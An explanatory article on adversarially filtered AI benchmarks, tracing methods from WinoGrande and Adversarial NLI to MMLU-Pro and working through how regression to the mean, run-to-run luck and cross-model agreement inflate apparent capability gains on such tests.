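# Adversarially filtered benchmarks and inflated estimates of AI capability gains

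## What is an adversarially filtered benchmark?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that people use to compare AI models. A model's score is normally the percentage of items it gets right. Companies publish these scores when they release a model. When someone writes that AI has become much better at law or programming over the past year, the evidence is very often a higher benchmark score.

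An adversarially filtered benchmark is one whose builders chose the items partly because existing models got them wrong. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) describes the general method, in which some process produces candidate items, often with the help of paid online workers, and the builders keep those that one or more models fail. The item pool is the full set of candidates before any were removed because of the models' answers. A filter model is one whose answers helped decide which items stayed, and an outside model is one that had no part in the choice. Several of the best-known benchmarks since 2018 used some version of this method, including Humanity's Last Exam, whose builders rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer.

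### Why builders look for items that models fail

Ordinary benchmarks become too easy as models improve. Bowman and Dahl recount that models came close to or passed the human score on all nine language-understanding tests in GLUE. The organisers asked other researchers for harder tests for a successor, SuperGLUE, but had to leave out most of the submissions because BERT, a language model Google had published in 2018, already matched or beat a majority vote of human workers on them. By 2021 newer models had left little room for improvement on the eight tests that remained.

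Scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, also levelled off. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that, more than a year later, the strongest models from several companies all scored between 86% and 87%, and the new GPT-4o scored 87.4%.

Items that every model solves add nothing to the difference between models, and errors in the answer key put the real ceiling below 100%. Small differences near the ceiling are also very hard to detect. A step from 80% to 81% removes one error in twenty, as does a step from 98% to 98.1%, but Bowman and Dahl point out that detecting the second takes about a hundred times as many items. When scores get close to the ceiling, the test's builder can therefore add a huge number of items or make the test harder, which is cheaper.

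Adversarial filtering does spread scores out again. GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo were one point apart on MMLU and nine points apart on its filtered successor, MMLU-Pro, though MMLU-Pro also has new questions and more answer options, so filtering can't account for the whole difference. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran eleven AI systems on 642 programming tasks taken from real software projects. The systems scored between 87.2% and 99.4% overall, and between 52.9% and 98.0% on a "Hard" split of 51 tasks selected partly using model failures. GPT-6-Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved the same number of the other 591 tasks, but GPT-6-Astra solved 46 of the hard ones and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 30.

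### Filtering a pool against one model

WinoGrande is a set of short questions about who or what a sentence refers to. One says that Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, so one of them had less time to get ready for school, and asks which one. To build the set, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) paid online workers to write 77,000 questions and kept the roughly 53,000 that passed a check by other workers. They then ran AFLite, an algorithm they developed to remove questions whose wording gives away the answer.

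It works like this. The researchers set 6,000 items aside and used them to train RoBERTa, a language model of the day, briefly on the task. RoBERTa then turned each of the remaining 47,000 items into an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises the text, and from that point the algorithm handles only the embeddings. In each round it draws 10,000 items at random, fits a linear classifier to them (a weighted sum of the numbers, about the simplest statistical model there is) and has the classifier guess the answers to all the items outside the draw. It does this 64 times with fresh draws. Every item then has a predictability score:

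score = correct guesses about the item ÷ all guesses about the item

In each round, the algorithm deletes the 500 highest-scoring items among those that score at least 0.75. It stops when a round finds fewer than 500 items to delete or when 10,000 or fewer remain. The final set had 12,282 items, about a quarter of the original number.

One of the deleted items said that a monkey loved playing with balls but ignored the blocks because it found "them" exciting, and asked what "them" referred to. "Loved" and "exciting" are both positive words, so a program can link them and choose the balls without knowing anything about monkeys or toys. Removing items like this seems a good idea, whatever one thinks of filtering in general.

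AFLite selected the items to delete using simple classifiers that worked from RoBERTa's embeddings. RoBERTa itself never answered a question during the filtering, so its score on the surviving items was not forced down to zero. After training on about 41,000 items, including the ones AFLite had deleted, RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test, where guessing gives 50% and people score 94.0%. When the researchers trained it on the filtered training items alone, it did no better than guessing. Later models scored higher, and *WinoWhat* (2025) lists GPT-4 at 87.5%.

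### Having people write until a model fails

AFLite requires a pool of items that have already been written. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes it from a second approach, in which people write new items and test them on the model as they go, continuing until it makes a mistake.

The standard example is *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019). NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a passage makes a statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Workers were given a passage and one of these three labels, and wrote a statement that fit the label but that they thought the model would get wrong. They immediately saw the model's answer and the probability it gave each label. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five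 times in the first round of collection and ten times in later ones. Two other people then checked each statement that had fooled the model, with a third to break ties, and the writer earned a bonus if the checkers confirmed the label. In one case, the passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. The worker wrote that the crowd thought they knew the goose's name, which is correct, but the model answered "neither".

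Only items that fooled the model and passed the check went into the test set. The researchers did this three times, with BERT as the filter model in round one and stronger RoBERTa models in rounds two and three. The work got harder as the models improved. Workers needed an average of 3.4 tries in the first round and 6.4 in the second, and the share of their statements that produced verified model errors fell from 18% to 8%.

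BERT scores 0.0% on the round-one test. Nie and colleagues say this is by design, since the test consists of BERT's own mistakes. In the later rounds, they trained several copies of RoBERTa and picked one at random for each turn. Those copies score about 20% on their own rounds, well below the 33% that guessing would give.

### Letting a panel vote

The third method tests a panel of models on each question and applies a rule to their combined answers. To build MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues ran eight models on the original MMLU. All eight were small, with 6 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and four were versions of Meta's Llama 2. The team considered a question too easy if more than four of the models answered it correctly, and removed 5,886 questions for this reason. They then added questions from other sources, used GPT-4-Turbo to write extra wrong options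 to increase the choices from four to ten, and had human experts review everything.

A filter that uses a panel of models is looser than the one in Adversarial NLI. An MMLU question could be kept if up to four of the eight models answered it correctly, so each model had probably answered a fair number of the remaining questions correctly when the filter was applied.

BigCodeBench-Hard applies a similar rule to programming. It keeps 148 of the 1,140 Python tasks in BigCodeBench. One criterion, according to Li (2026) in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, is that fewer than half of a panel solved the task. In *Seed-Coder* (2025), the same small model solves 53.3% of the full set and 26.4% of the hard one. In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025), each of six models fails between 68% and 77% of the hard tasks, and all six fail the same 76 tasks.

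Nothing fixes the threshold, and builders have put it in quite different places:

- *LIME* (2024), a test for models that handle images, drops a question when six or more of ten models get it right. Questions that no model solves go to GPT-4V and then to human reviewers, in case the question itself is faulty.
- *ProactiveBench* (2026) drops a sample when only 6 of 22 models answer it correctly on the first turn, on the view that such a sample gives its answer away.
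- Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, are much more cautious. They call an item easy only if all seven of their models answer it correctly with high confidence, and even then they put back a random tenth of the easy items.

### SWAG and HellaSwag

One pair of benchmarks showed early on how much depends on the choice of filter model. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) used captions of video clips and asked models to pick what happens next from four endings. In one example, a woman on a stage takes a seat at the piano, and the possible endings include that she sets her fingers on the keys and that she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll.

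The true caption supplied the right ending. A language model wrote 1,023 candidate wrong endings for each caption, and the filter selected among these rather than among whole questions. In each round, the algorithm used a set of classifiers to distinguish the real ending from the generated ones. It then replaced wrong endings that the classifiers had identified with ones they had mistaken for real, until their accuracy was close to chance. Zellers and colleagues deliberately kept the classifiers shallow, basing them on stylistic features such as length, common words and the probability a language model assigned to the sentence.

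SWAG, a test meant to require common sense about the physical world, came out in August 2018. The best model then scored 59.2%, while people scored 88%. One of SWAG's creators, tested as an expert, scored 85.0% on a sample of the questions. About two months later, in October, *BERT* (2018) reported 86.3%, nearly matching the human score of 88%. RoBERTa later reached 89.9%, according to *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019).

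In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) trained and tested BERT on damaged versions of SWAG to find out whether it had acquired common sense. With the context removed, so that BERT saw only the four endings, it still picked the right one 74.8% of the time. Shuffling the words within each ending instead lowered its accuracy by less than ten points. With both changes it scored 60.4%, slightly more than the previous best model had scored on the intact test. They concluded that BERT was mostly detecting the difference between human and machine writing. The shallow filter had removed the traces of machine writing that shallow models could detect, but BERT could detect traces that remained.

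They then built a successor, HellaSwag, with a better text generator, longer passages from how-to articles, and BERT-Large (the bigger version of BERT) as the filter. BERT-Large scored 47.3% on it, against 95.6% for people. Seven months earlier, BERT had come within two points of the human score on SWAG, and it had not become less capable since. The new material may account for some of the drop, but the filter clearly contributed. On the how-to portion, before human checking, BERT-Large scored about 41% when it was the filter and 63% when the smaller BERT-Base was. Models not used in the filtering also scored lower. The system that had led on SWAG with 59% scored 33.3% on HellaSwag.

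Zellers and colleagues also fitted a trend line to their launch scores. They estimated that without better algorithms or hardware, reaching human level on HellaSwag would take a billion GPU-hours of training, or over 100,000 years on a single graphics processor. Both improved, and in March 2023 OpenAI reported a score of 95.3% for GPT-4.

### Filtered benchmarks since 2018

Benchmark developers still use adversarial filtering. The table below starts with ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions from the Allen Institute for AI, and runs to 2026.

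| Benchmark | Filter models | Rule | Best score at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (2018) | A text-retrieval program and a word-association program | Keep questions that both fail | About chance (25%) |
| SWAG (2018) | Shallow classifiers of style | Swap in wrong endings that fool them | 59.2% |
| HellaSwag (2019) | BERT-Large | Swap in wrong endings that fool it | 47.3% |
| WinoGrande (2019) | Linear classifiers on RoBERTa's embeddings | Delete items that at least 75% of guesses get right, 500 at a time | 79.1% |
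| Adversarial NLI (2019) | BERT, then RoBERTa | People write until the model fails | 55.1% |
| MMLU-Pro (2024) | Eight small open models | Drop questions that more than four answer correctly | 72.6% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (2024) | A panel of models | Keep tasks that fewer than half solve | 26.4% (one small model, 2025) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (2025) | Leading models of 2024 | Keep expert questions that the models fail | Under 10% |
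| SWE-Bench Pro V2, Hard split (2026) | Five model families | Keep tasks that at least two families fail | 98.0% |

Much of the spread in the last column probably comes from how close the filter models were in capability to the best models at the time. HellaSwag was filtered with the strongest model its builders had, and its launch score was low. MMLU-Pro's filter models were much weaker than GPT-4o, which scored 72.6%.

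A filtered set does not have to be hard for every model, and two things explain the 98.0% in the bottom row. A task could qualify as hard even if three of the five families solved it. Dan and colleagues also edited the instructions of 39 of the 51 tasks after selecting them, so the original instructions may have caused some of the earlier failures.

### What a later rise might mean

Suppose a new model scores far higher than an earlier one on one of these sets. The measured gain is the rise in score from the earlier model to the later one on the filtered items. The pool gain is the rise the same two models would show on the whole item pool. A score chart shows the measured gain, but most readers want to know something like the pool gain.

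The gap between two models can be much larger on a filtered benchmark than on ordinary test items. In round one of Adversarial NLI, BERT scores 0.0% by construction, while RoBERTa, trained on the same two ordinary datasets, scores 47.6%. On those datasets' own test items, RoBERTa leads BERT by 1.3 points on one and about 4 on the other. The comparison is rough, because these items have shorter passages and come from a different pool than round one. Still, it would be strange to describe the step from BERT to RoBERTa as 48 points of progress in reading. A model can score well on items another model got wrong by making fewer mistakes or, as Bowman and Dahl observe, merely by making different ones.

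*ProactiveBench* argues that filtering cannot affect future models, because all of them will face the same data. This argument is reasonable when neither model in a comparison was used for filtering or is closely related to one that was. It is much weaker when the earlier model helped choose the items, as is often the case on a new benchmark.

The filter effect is also separate from contamination, where test items have leaked into a model's training data. It comes from the choice of items and would appear even if no model had ever seen any of them. So when a score on a filtered benchmark rises from 10% to 40%, the score alone doesn't show how much of the rise is due to the choice of items and how much would also have appeared on the whole item pool.

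## Why does a model score above zero on questions chosen because it failed them?

Suppose a benchmark builder keeps the questions a model failed and then runs the same model on them again. BERT scores 0.0% on round one of Adversarial NLI because it always computes the same answer from the same text. Most current models instead build an answer by drawing one piece of text after another at random from a set of probabilities, so a second attempt can succeed. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) attribute the above-zero launch scores on *Humanity's Last Exam* to "inherent noise in model inference".

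The retest score is what a filter model scores when it runs again on the items kept because it failed them. A model that gets 70% on the whole item pool could well get 28% on the items it failed, with no change to the model.

### Regression to the mean

Francis Galton, a Victorian scientist, first noticed the effect in seeds. Large seeds had offspring smaller than themselves, and small seeds had larger ones. He then collected the heights of 928 adult children of 205 couples. In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), he reported that children were on average two-thirds as far from the average height as their parents. If a couple's average height was three inches above the norm, their children averaged two inches above it.

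Selection produces this effect in both directions. In the same data, men three inches above the norm had parents who averaged only one inch above it. Galton explained the effect by ancestry, arguing that children also inherit from remoter ancestors, who are average on the whole, and that this dilutes the parents' contribution. But ancestry doesn't explain why the parents were closer to average than their sons, because a son's height can't affect his parents' height. The effect arises because anyone who picks out the extreme cases on one measurement will pick some that are extreme for reasons that don't affect the other measurement. Regression to the mean is the tendency of such cases to come out less extreme when someone measures them again.

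*Francis Galton and regression to the mean* (Senn, 2011) gives a medical example with 1,000 simulated people, each with two blood pressure readings and no treatment in between. On the first reading, 285 had high blood pressure. Their average was more than 2 mmHg lower on the second reading, although the average of the whole group hardly changed. Other people had gone from normal to high, but a doctor who called back only the 285 would miss them.

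### One model, two runs

Each item has a success probability p, the chance that the model gets it right on any one attempt. E[…] denotes the average over all items in the pool, so μ = E[p] is the model's expected score on the pool. If μ = 70% and the pool has 1,000 items, the model should solve about 700 and fail about 300, and the builder keeps the ones it failed.

How many of these will the model solve next time? An item with p = 0.8 has a 20% chance of failing the first run and then an 80% chance of passing the second, so it has a 16% chance of doing both. For any item the chance is (1 − p) × p, as long as the runs are independent. The retest score is the share of items that fail and then pass, divided by the share that fail:

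retest score = E[p(1 − p)] ÷ E[1 − p]

The bottom of this fraction is 1 − μ, or 30%. The top depends on how widely p varies between items. If every item had p = 0.7, the top would be 21% and the retest score 70%, because the builder would learn nothing about an item from a failure. If the model always solved 700 items and never solved the other 300, the top and the retest score would both be zero.

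Item consistency, written ρ, measures where a model lies between these extremes:

ρ = Var(p) ÷ (μ(1 − μ))

Var(p) is the variance of p, its average squared distance from μ. For a given μ, its maximum is μ(1 − μ), reached when every p is 0 or 1, so ρ runs from 0 (pure luck) to 1 (always the same result). The correlation between the model's results on two runs also equals ρ.

The retest score follows in a few lines. Multiplying out the top of the fraction gives

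E[p(1 − p)] = μ − E[p²]

The variance is also equal to E[p²] − μ², so E[p²] can be replaced by μ² + Var(p):

E[p(1 − p)] = μ − μ² − Var(p) = μ(1 − μ) − Var(p)

By the definition of ρ, Var(p) is ρ × μ(1 − μ), and so

E[p(1 − p)] = μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ)

Dividing by 1 − μ leaves

retest score = μ(1 − ρ)

With μ = 70% and ρ = 0.6, this is 0.7 × 0.4 = 28%, so the model solves 84 of the 300 items it previously failed. Its score on them moves 40% of the way from zero back to 70%. Here ρ plays the same role as Galton's two-thirds does for heights.

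The model also fails 84 of the 700 items it solved the first time, so its score on the whole pool stays at 70%. But the builder discarded those 700 items, so only the improvements are visible, as with Senn's 285 patients.

Filtering was still useful in this example because it selected items that are harder for this model, which scores 28% on them and 70% on the pool. The rest of the drop, from 28% to zero, was bad luck on one run. Anyone who records that run as a score of 0% and compares it with a later run will report a 28-point gain even though the model has not changed.

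### Demanding several failures

A builder can reduce the role of luck by running the model several times and keeping only the items it fails every time. How well this works depends on the full distribution of p, so the calculation needs an assumption about its shape. A common choice is the Beta distribution, which has parameters a and b and mean a ÷ (a + b). Setting a = 0.467 and b = 0.2 gives μ = 70% and ρ = 0.6, as before. About half the items then have p above 0.9, and around an eighth have p below 0.1.

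The parameters behave rather like counts of earlier successes and failures. Each new failure adds one to b, so after k failures the expected score on the next run is

a ÷ (a + b + k)

| Failures required | Items left out of 1,000 | Score on the next run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 70% |
| 1 | 300 | 28% |
| 2 | 216 | 17.5% |
| 4 | 156 | 10% |
| 10 | 101 | 4.4% |

Keeping only questions the model failed ten times in a row doesn't bring its score to zero, because some of the 101 remaining items are ones it can solve occasionally but failed all ten times by chance.

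Xu, Yan and colleagues took this much further in *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of how to tell whether training has improved a model. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 128 attempts at each of a set of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. It failed 25 of the problems on every attempt. They then gave the same untrained model another 128 attempts at each of those 25, and it solved seven. It solved each of the seven only once, so its score per attempt was about 0.2%. But a common way of measuring new abilities counts a problem as gained if the later model solves it even once, and by that measure the model had gained 28% of the problems it previously couldn't solve. Over 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, the average was 17.6%.

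### Where the luck comes from

Random sampling is the most obvious source of this luck. Developers control it with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable next piece of text, which should make its answers repeatable. Xu and colleagues tested this on 200 mathematics problems. When they sent 64 requests at a time, 8% of the problems changed between right and wrong from one run to the next. Sending requests one by one reduced this to 2%. The computers that run these models process many requests together, and the grouping slightly alters the calculations. In the worked example above, about 17% of items (168 of 1,000) change between runs, so a temperature of zero removes much of the luck but not all of it.

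On multiple-choice questions, a model can also score by guessing. Suppose it knows the answers to half the items and picks at random among four options on the others. It scores 62.5% on the pool, and ρ is 0.6. It fails only items it guessed on, so its retest score is 25%. The score stays at 25% even if the filter keeps only items the model has failed ten times. Real models usually favour one wrong answer instead of guessing evenly, but the example shows why the falling scores in the table depend on the Beta assumption.

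The wording of the prompt matters too. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded benchmark questions without changing their meaning, and on average models gave two or more different answers to between 15% and 30% of them. The order of the options can have a similar effect. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) found that when the order changed on ten-option questions, a model lost 16% to 20% of its correct answers to easy questions and at least half of those to hard ones. A filtered benchmark consists mostly of hard questions, so the figure for those is more relevant.

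Conditions outside the model can also change its results. A correct solution fails if it exceeds a limit on time or answer length, and a solution that fits the limit on one run may exceed it on the next. Web searches return different pages, and the grading program can misread an answer. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues list these among the causes of unstable results. In their tests, they counted any run that took longer than 120 seconds as wrong.

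Some of these causes don't vary when the same team repeats a test with the same settings. But the filtering run and the run behind a published score often differ in prompt, time limit or grader. Luck therefore usually creates a larger difference between those two runs than a team would find by repeating its own test.

### How consistent are language models?

A model that answers very consistently will score close to zero on the retest. At μ = 70% and ρ = 0.97, for example, the formula gives a retest score of only 2%. Whether modern models score this low depends on what ρ is in practice.

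Mustahsan and colleagues measured it directly in October 2025, with 64 runs per question for most models. They used GAIA, a set of questions that call for reasoning and tools such as web search, and 50 questions from FRAMES, which require a model to combine facts from several documents. Their statistic, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between questions, and it equals ρ when answers are marked right or wrong. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, measured the same quantity for small open models on 2,000 items from MMLU-Pro, with ten runs each at a temperature of 0.7. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula to their figures.

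| Model | Test | Score (μ) | Item consistency (ρ) | Implied retest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with search | FRAMES | 77.3% | 0.50 | 39% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | FRAMES | 68.4% | 0.66 | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | FRAMES | 62.3% | 0.71 | 18% |
| GPT-5 with search | GAIA, easiest level | 62.3% | 0.77 | 14% |
| GPT-5 with search | GAIA, hardest level | 44.2% | 0.63 | 16% |
| GPT-4o with search | GAIA, hardest level | 6.6% | 0.30 | 5% |
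| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro | 38.6% | 0.74 | 10% |
| Qwen3 8B | MMLU-Pro | 47.7% | 0.96 | 2% |

Models' scores on questions they previously failed vary widely. If someone had filtered FRAMES using one run of GPT-5, the model would have scored about 39% on the questions it failed in that run. Qwen3 8B would have scored 2% on its own failures from MMLU-Pro, which is effectively zero. The figures for GAIA's hardest level are rough because they rest on only 26 questions.

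In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang (2025) grouped models by overall score and found that their success rates on individual questions fit a Beta distribution in which a and b add up to about 1. This implies ρ = 0.5 and a retest score of half the pool score. The estimate of ρ is probably too low for any single model, because Wang pooled the answers of all the models in a group, which counts disagreements between models as luck. Better models also had more questions that they nearly always or nearly never solved. That supports the objection to some extent, though GPT-5 was both more accurate and less consistent than GPT-4o on FRAMES.

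The best evidence for near-deterministic models comes from predicting survey answers. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models predict how 340 people would answer two survey questions, ten times each. Consistency was 0.97 to 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and 0.60 to 0.77 for GPT-5.4-mini. But a hard exam question can take pages of reasoning, so two attempts have many more places to diverge than in a short judgement about how a described person would answer.

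In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 retry harder problems that it had failed, this time asking itself ten yes-or-no questions and revising its answer. It solved 18% of the AIME problems and 5% of those from Humanity's Last Exam, although the extra thinking gave it a better chance than a plain retest would.

A model's overall score can stay steady even when its results on many individual items change. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-language models, ran each model three times per benchmark and found that almost 90% of the scores varied by less than one point. Many individual results could still have changed between those runs. In the worked example, the results on 168 of the 1,000 items change between runs, but the gains and losses nearly cancel, so the total typically differs from 70% by only about 0.9 points.

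### When the second run is a newer version

Cacioli used the MMLU-Pro runs mainly to compare model versions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 8B, and Qwen3 8B 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B. To find out which items had changed, Cacioli borrowed a method that psychologists use to decide whether a patient has really improved. The method divides the change in an item's success rate by the change that measurement error alone would typically produce, and counts the item as reliably changed if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

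For Llama, 321 items reliably improved and 270 reliably deteriorated. For Qwen, the figures were 306 and 254. Each small rise in the total was therefore a net gain of about 50 items, out of more than 550 that reliably changed.

The changes depended heavily on how often the model initially solved an item. Of the items Llama 3 initially solved at most 20% of the time, 163 improved and none deteriorated, while of those it solved at least 80% of the time, 105 deteriorated and none improved. Qwen showed much the same pattern. Cacioli describes this as consistent with regression towards the middle.

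Part of the pattern arises because Cacioli's analysis left out any item that both versions always failed or both always solved. An item with a success rate of zero in the old version could therefore be included only if the new version solved it at least once. Run-to-run luck can't account for much of the rest, because each success rate was an average over ten runs and these averages were very stable, with reliabilities between 0.97 and 0.996. Yet the typical reliable change was 50 percentage points for Llama and 90 for Qwen. The old and new versions mostly did well on different items, much as the children Galton studied differed from their parents.

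Regression also failed to explain which subjects gained and lost. Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 both improved in economics and psychology, but Llama 3.1 improved in law and got worse at physics, while Qwen3 did the opposite. Cacioli argues that regression doesn't depend on the subject, so if it were the whole explanation, the same subjects should have declined in both families. This seems right as long as the two older models had similar strengths. If Llama 3 had been unusually good at physics for its size, regression alone would predict some decline there. Still, it is more natural to conclude, as Cacioli does, that the developers' changes to training helped with some subjects and hurt others.

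## How much of the next model's gain is real?

In the running example, the unchanged filter model gets 28% of its own failures right on a second try. But a score chart usually compares the filter model with a newer one. Nobody picked these items for the newer model's failures, so its score isn't lowered by selection for bad luck, and it may also be a better model.

Shashwat Goel's *What does your benchmark actually measure?* (2026) works through the simplest case. A builder runs a leading model and keeps only the 30% of items it gets wrong, so the model scores 0% at launch. Suppose all the items are alike and one model's errors don't help predict another's. A new model only as strong as the first should then score 70%, a 70-point gain with no progress.

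Goel calls this assumption a "grave sin", and adds that many of the discarded items may have been easier for any model built like current ones. The actual rise in score depends on how much the two models fail the same items. Goel's weaker claim, that even some randomness could make scores grow faster than capabilities, still holds, and the size of the effect can be estimated with a short calculation.

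### The score of an outside model

Call the filter model F and the outside model N, and give each of them 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their scores on the whole pool are μF and μN. The builder keeps the share of items that F fails, which is 1 − μF. N's score on those items is the share that N solves and F fails, divided by the share that F fails:

score of N = (μN − E[FN]) ÷ (1 − μF)

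E[FN] is the share of items that both models solve. If their results were unrelated, it would be μF × μN. The covariance, Cov(F,N), is the amount by which it exceeds that product. Putting μF × μN + Cov(F,N) in place of E[FN] gives

score of N = μN − Cov(F,N) ÷ (1 − μF)

So N scores what it would on the pool, minus a penalty for resembling F. Cross-model agreement, written φ, is the same covariance on a scale where 1 means that the two models succeed and fail on exactly the same items:

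φ = Cov(F,N) ÷ √(μF(1 − μF) × μN(1 − μN))

In terms of φ, the formula becomes

score of N = μN − φ × √(μF × μN(1 − μN) ÷ (1 − μF))

If the two models are equally strong, the square root reduces to μ and the score is μ(1 − φ). When φ = 0, this gives Goel's 70%.

It is also the retest formula with φ in place of item consistency, ρ. A retest compares F with a model that has exactly F's strengths and weaknesses. For two equally strong and equally consistent models, φ can't be higher than ρ, because the models don't share the luck of a particular run. An outsider as good as F should therefore do at least as well on F's failures as F does on a retest.

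### How much do models agree?

Chen (2026) measured φ among current models in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* For 15 models from nine families, the average was 0.46 on a mixture of four largely solved benchmarks and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro. For a group of 67 models, it was 0.53 on the mathematics problems of MATH-500. If F and an outsider both score 70% on a pool, these values imply that the outsider will score between 33% and 43% on F's failures.

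The average correlations are probably a little low for models of similar strength, because Chen's pairs include leading models alongside cheap ones, and two models with different scores can't agree perfectly. MMLU-Pro's filter also removed many questions that nearly every model solves, which would have raised the correlation.

Wang provides a separate check. For two equally strong models, the variance of the difference between their results on an item is 2(1 − φ) times the variance of either model's results. Wang found that these two variances are usually about equal, across more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and many benchmarks. This implies that φ is about 0.5, so an outsider gets about half its usual score on the items an equally strong model failed.

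Image recognition offers a much more extreme case. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built a test set, ImageNet-A, from photographs that fooled ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. DenseNet-121, a classifier that was not used in the filtering, still scored only about 2%. Classifiers usually score 90% or more on ordinary photographs of the same 200 kinds of object.

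Hendrycks and colleagues tested each photograph in ten different crops on two versions of ResNet-50. They discarded it if either version got any crop right or gave the correct answer a probability above 15%. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed. This filter removed most of the near misses, so DenseNet-121's score of 2% doesn't show how closely it agrees with ResNet-50 on a single attempt. If one failure by ResNet-50 had been enough to keep a photograph, that score would imply that the two classifiers agree almost perfectly.

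### Splitting a 42-point gain

In the earlier example, F scores 70% on the pool of 1,000 items, with ρ = 0.6, and the builder keeps the 300 items that F fails. A newer outside model, N, scores 75% on the pool, with φ = 0.5. The formula gives N a score of 75 − 33 = 42% on the kept items. The chart therefore shows a rise from 0% for F to 42% for N, although N scores only five points higher than F on the full pool.

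Two intermediate steps show where the 42 points come from. The first is to run F again, and the second is to replace F with an equally strong outside model that has the same φ as N.

| Model | Score on the pool | Score on the kept items | Rise | Source of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, on the run that selected the items | 70% | 0% | | |
| F, run again | 70% | 28% | 28 points | Luck |
| An outside model as strong as F | 70% | 35% | 7 points | Weaknesses peculiar to F |
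| N | 75% | 42% | 7 points | The 5-point pool gain |

The second step occurs even though the outsider is only as strong as F. The outsider solves 105 of the kept items, while F solves 84 on its second run. But the outsider has its own weaknesses, and it solves 595 of the 700 discarded items, of which F would solve 616. Over the whole pool, the outsider's 21-item lead on the kept items and its 21-item deficit on the discarded ones cancel out. The benchmark shows only the lead, because the builder removed the items where the deficit would appear.

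N solves 50 more items in the pool than the equally strong outsider. Of these, 21 are in the kept set (7% of its 300 items) and 29 are among the discarded items.

So 35 of the 42 points would have appeared without any progress. If the builder reran F before launch and published 28% as its score, the measured gain would be 14 points, and half of it would reflect the pool gain. The other half would come from F's peculiar weaknesses, because a fresh run removes only the luck.

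The 35-point total depends only on F's pool score and φ, while F's consistency determines how much of it comes from luck and how much from F's peculiar weaknesses. If F always gave the same answers and φ were still 0.5, all 35 points would come from its peculiar weaknesses. Qwen3 8B is very consistent, with a retest score of about 2% on MMLU-Pro. If φ were 0.38, the average Chen found on that benchmark, an equally strong outsider would get about 30% of the same items right. The filter can therefore inflate later gains even if the filter model scores near zero when rerun, though a builder might easily take that score as evidence that it can't.

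The 35 points also stay the same however good N is, so the filter is most misleading when N is only slightly better. If N scored 90% on the pool and φ were still 0.5, it would get 67% on the kept items, and nearly half of its rise would reflect real improvement.

### The same progress in larger units

Even without luck or peculiar weaknesses, points on a filtered benchmark would be larger than points on the pool. Suppose both models always give the same result on an item, and N solves everything F solves plus 50 more. On the pool, the gain is 50 out of 1,000, or 5 points. On the kept items it is 50 out of 300, or 16.7 points. In this case φ is 0.88, the highest value that scores of 70% and 75% allow, and the formula reduces to

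measured gain = pool gain ÷ (1 − μF)

The number of newly solved items is the same in both calculations. Only the denominator has shrunk, because the builder removed 700 items on which the models tied. Both figures are correct, just as a rise of 5 degrees Celsius is also a rise of 9 degrees Fahrenheit. The 16.7 points mean that N has eliminated a sixth of F's errors, which may matter more than the five points to someone who has to check the model's work.

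The pool's scale also depends on which items the builder included, so the pool gain isn't a definitive measure either. *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that often subjective choices about which tasks to include stretch some parts of a score scale and compress others. If the builder had added another 1,000 trivial items that both models solve, the pool gain would have been 2.5 points. The measured gain would still be 16.7 points, because the filter would have removed the added items.

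Unlike luck, which produces a 28-point gain without any progress, stretching produces no gain without progress, since a model that solved exactly what F solves would score zero. Stretching still misleads people who compare a 16.7-point rise on a filtered benchmark with a 5-point rise on an ordinary one, or who read the filtered result as a 16.7-point rise on the pool.

MMLU-Pro spreads out the scores of models that were not used to filter its questions. Wang and colleagues report that Gemini-1.5-Flash, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Phi-3-medium and Qwen1.5-110B all scored between 78% and 82% on MMLU, but their scores on MMLU-Pro spanned about 10 points.

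Removing easy questions could explain most of this. By Li's count, MMLU-Pro retained about half of the original MMLU questions in the subjects it kept. If two models did equally well on the half that was removed, the gap between them would double, from 4 points to 8. Doubling would explain much less of the nine-point gap on MMLU-Pro between GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo, which were one point apart on MMLU.

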